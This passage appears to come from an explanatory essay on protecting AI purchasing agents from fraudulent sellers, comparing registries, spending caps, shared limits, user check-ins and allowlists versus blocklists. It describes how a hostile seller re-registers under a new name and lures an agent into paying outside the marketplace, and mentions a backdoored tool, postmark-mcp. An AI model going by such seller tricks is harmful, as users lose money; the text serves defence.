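- Ask the user if only the behaviour matches.
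- Spend at most $50 with an unfamiliar seller that matches nothing.

The agent looks up InkField's account and domain in the registry and finds no match. The offer is below the $50 cap, so the agent starts to negotiate. InkField then says the checkout has failed and gives the agent a wallet to pay into. The wallet is a new identifier, so the agent checks the registry again.

If InkField has kept TonerBarn's old wallet, the agent refuses and reports a sighting. The registry can then add InkField's account and domain to the entry, so the next agent will refuse before negotiating.

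If the wallet is new, only the seller's behaviour matches the registry entry. The agent tells its user that the seller is new and wants payment outside the marketplace, where the buyer may have no protection. The user may know something the agent doesn't, such as whether the marketplace has announced a fault. Asking is worthwhile if it can prevent a large enough loss. If 40% of sellers who make this request are dishonest, the expected loss on a $45 purchase is $18, which justifies a minute of the user's time. On a 50-cent purchase it is 20 cents, and the agent might do better to buy elsewhere without asking. Asking too often will also teach the user to approve everything.

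If InkField has changed its trick as well, nothing matches. The agent pays and loses $45, though the cap would have prevented a $4,500 theft.

If each agent has a separate $50 cap, a thousand agents can still lose $50,000 to one seller. AgentValve makes them share a single limit. Caps are also an inefficient form of dues, because when a cap stops an agent from placing a large order with an honest newcomer, both sides miss a worthwhile trade. Friedman and Resnick find that such slow starts waste more than dues that benefit the other party. If the seller can afford to wait for the money, payment after delivery would protect the buyer and still let a large order go ahead.

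### Dealing only with approved parties

A hostile agent gains nothing from a new name if other agents deal only with parties on an allowlist, because the new name isn't on the list. Software distributors also choose between open entry and prior approval. Pautsch and colleagues point out that the code libraries npm and PyPI let almost anyone publish after light checks, while Apple's App Store and CRAN, a library for the statistical language R, review submissions by hand.

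In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 parties are hostile, and a blocklist names 60 hostile parties and 20 innocent ones. An allowlist could instead name 500 parties, one of which is hostile because the reviewers made a mistake.

| | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile parties that agents can still deal with | 40 | 1 |
| The same, after every listed cheat returns under a new name | 100 | 1 |
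| Innocent parties that agents refuse | 20 | 9,401 |

The allowlist is far safer but excludes 95% of honest businesses. It imposes the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model in their harshest form, since a newcomer can't trade at all until somebody has reviewed it. Reviews take time and money, so large established firms will usually get onto the list first. Whoever runs the list also gains power over who can sell to agents.

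Approval can go out of date as well. A reviewer who examined postmark-mcp before the backdoor appeared would have found nothing wrong. An allowlist for tools should therefore approve a particular version, identified by its hash, and require a new review when the code changes. Bianco ranks hashes lowest because attackers can change them easily. On an allowlist this is an advantage, because any change to the file removes its approval.

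The better choice depends on how many parties an agent needs. A company's purchasing agent may deal with 50 suppliers a year, few enough for staff to approve each one before the agent sends any money. A shopping agent limited to 50 shops would be of little use to someone looking for a rare spare part. Such an agent could instead buy freely from approved shops, cap its spending at unfamiliar ones and refuse those on the blocklist. TonerBarn could still return under a new name, but it could steal only small amounts at a time.
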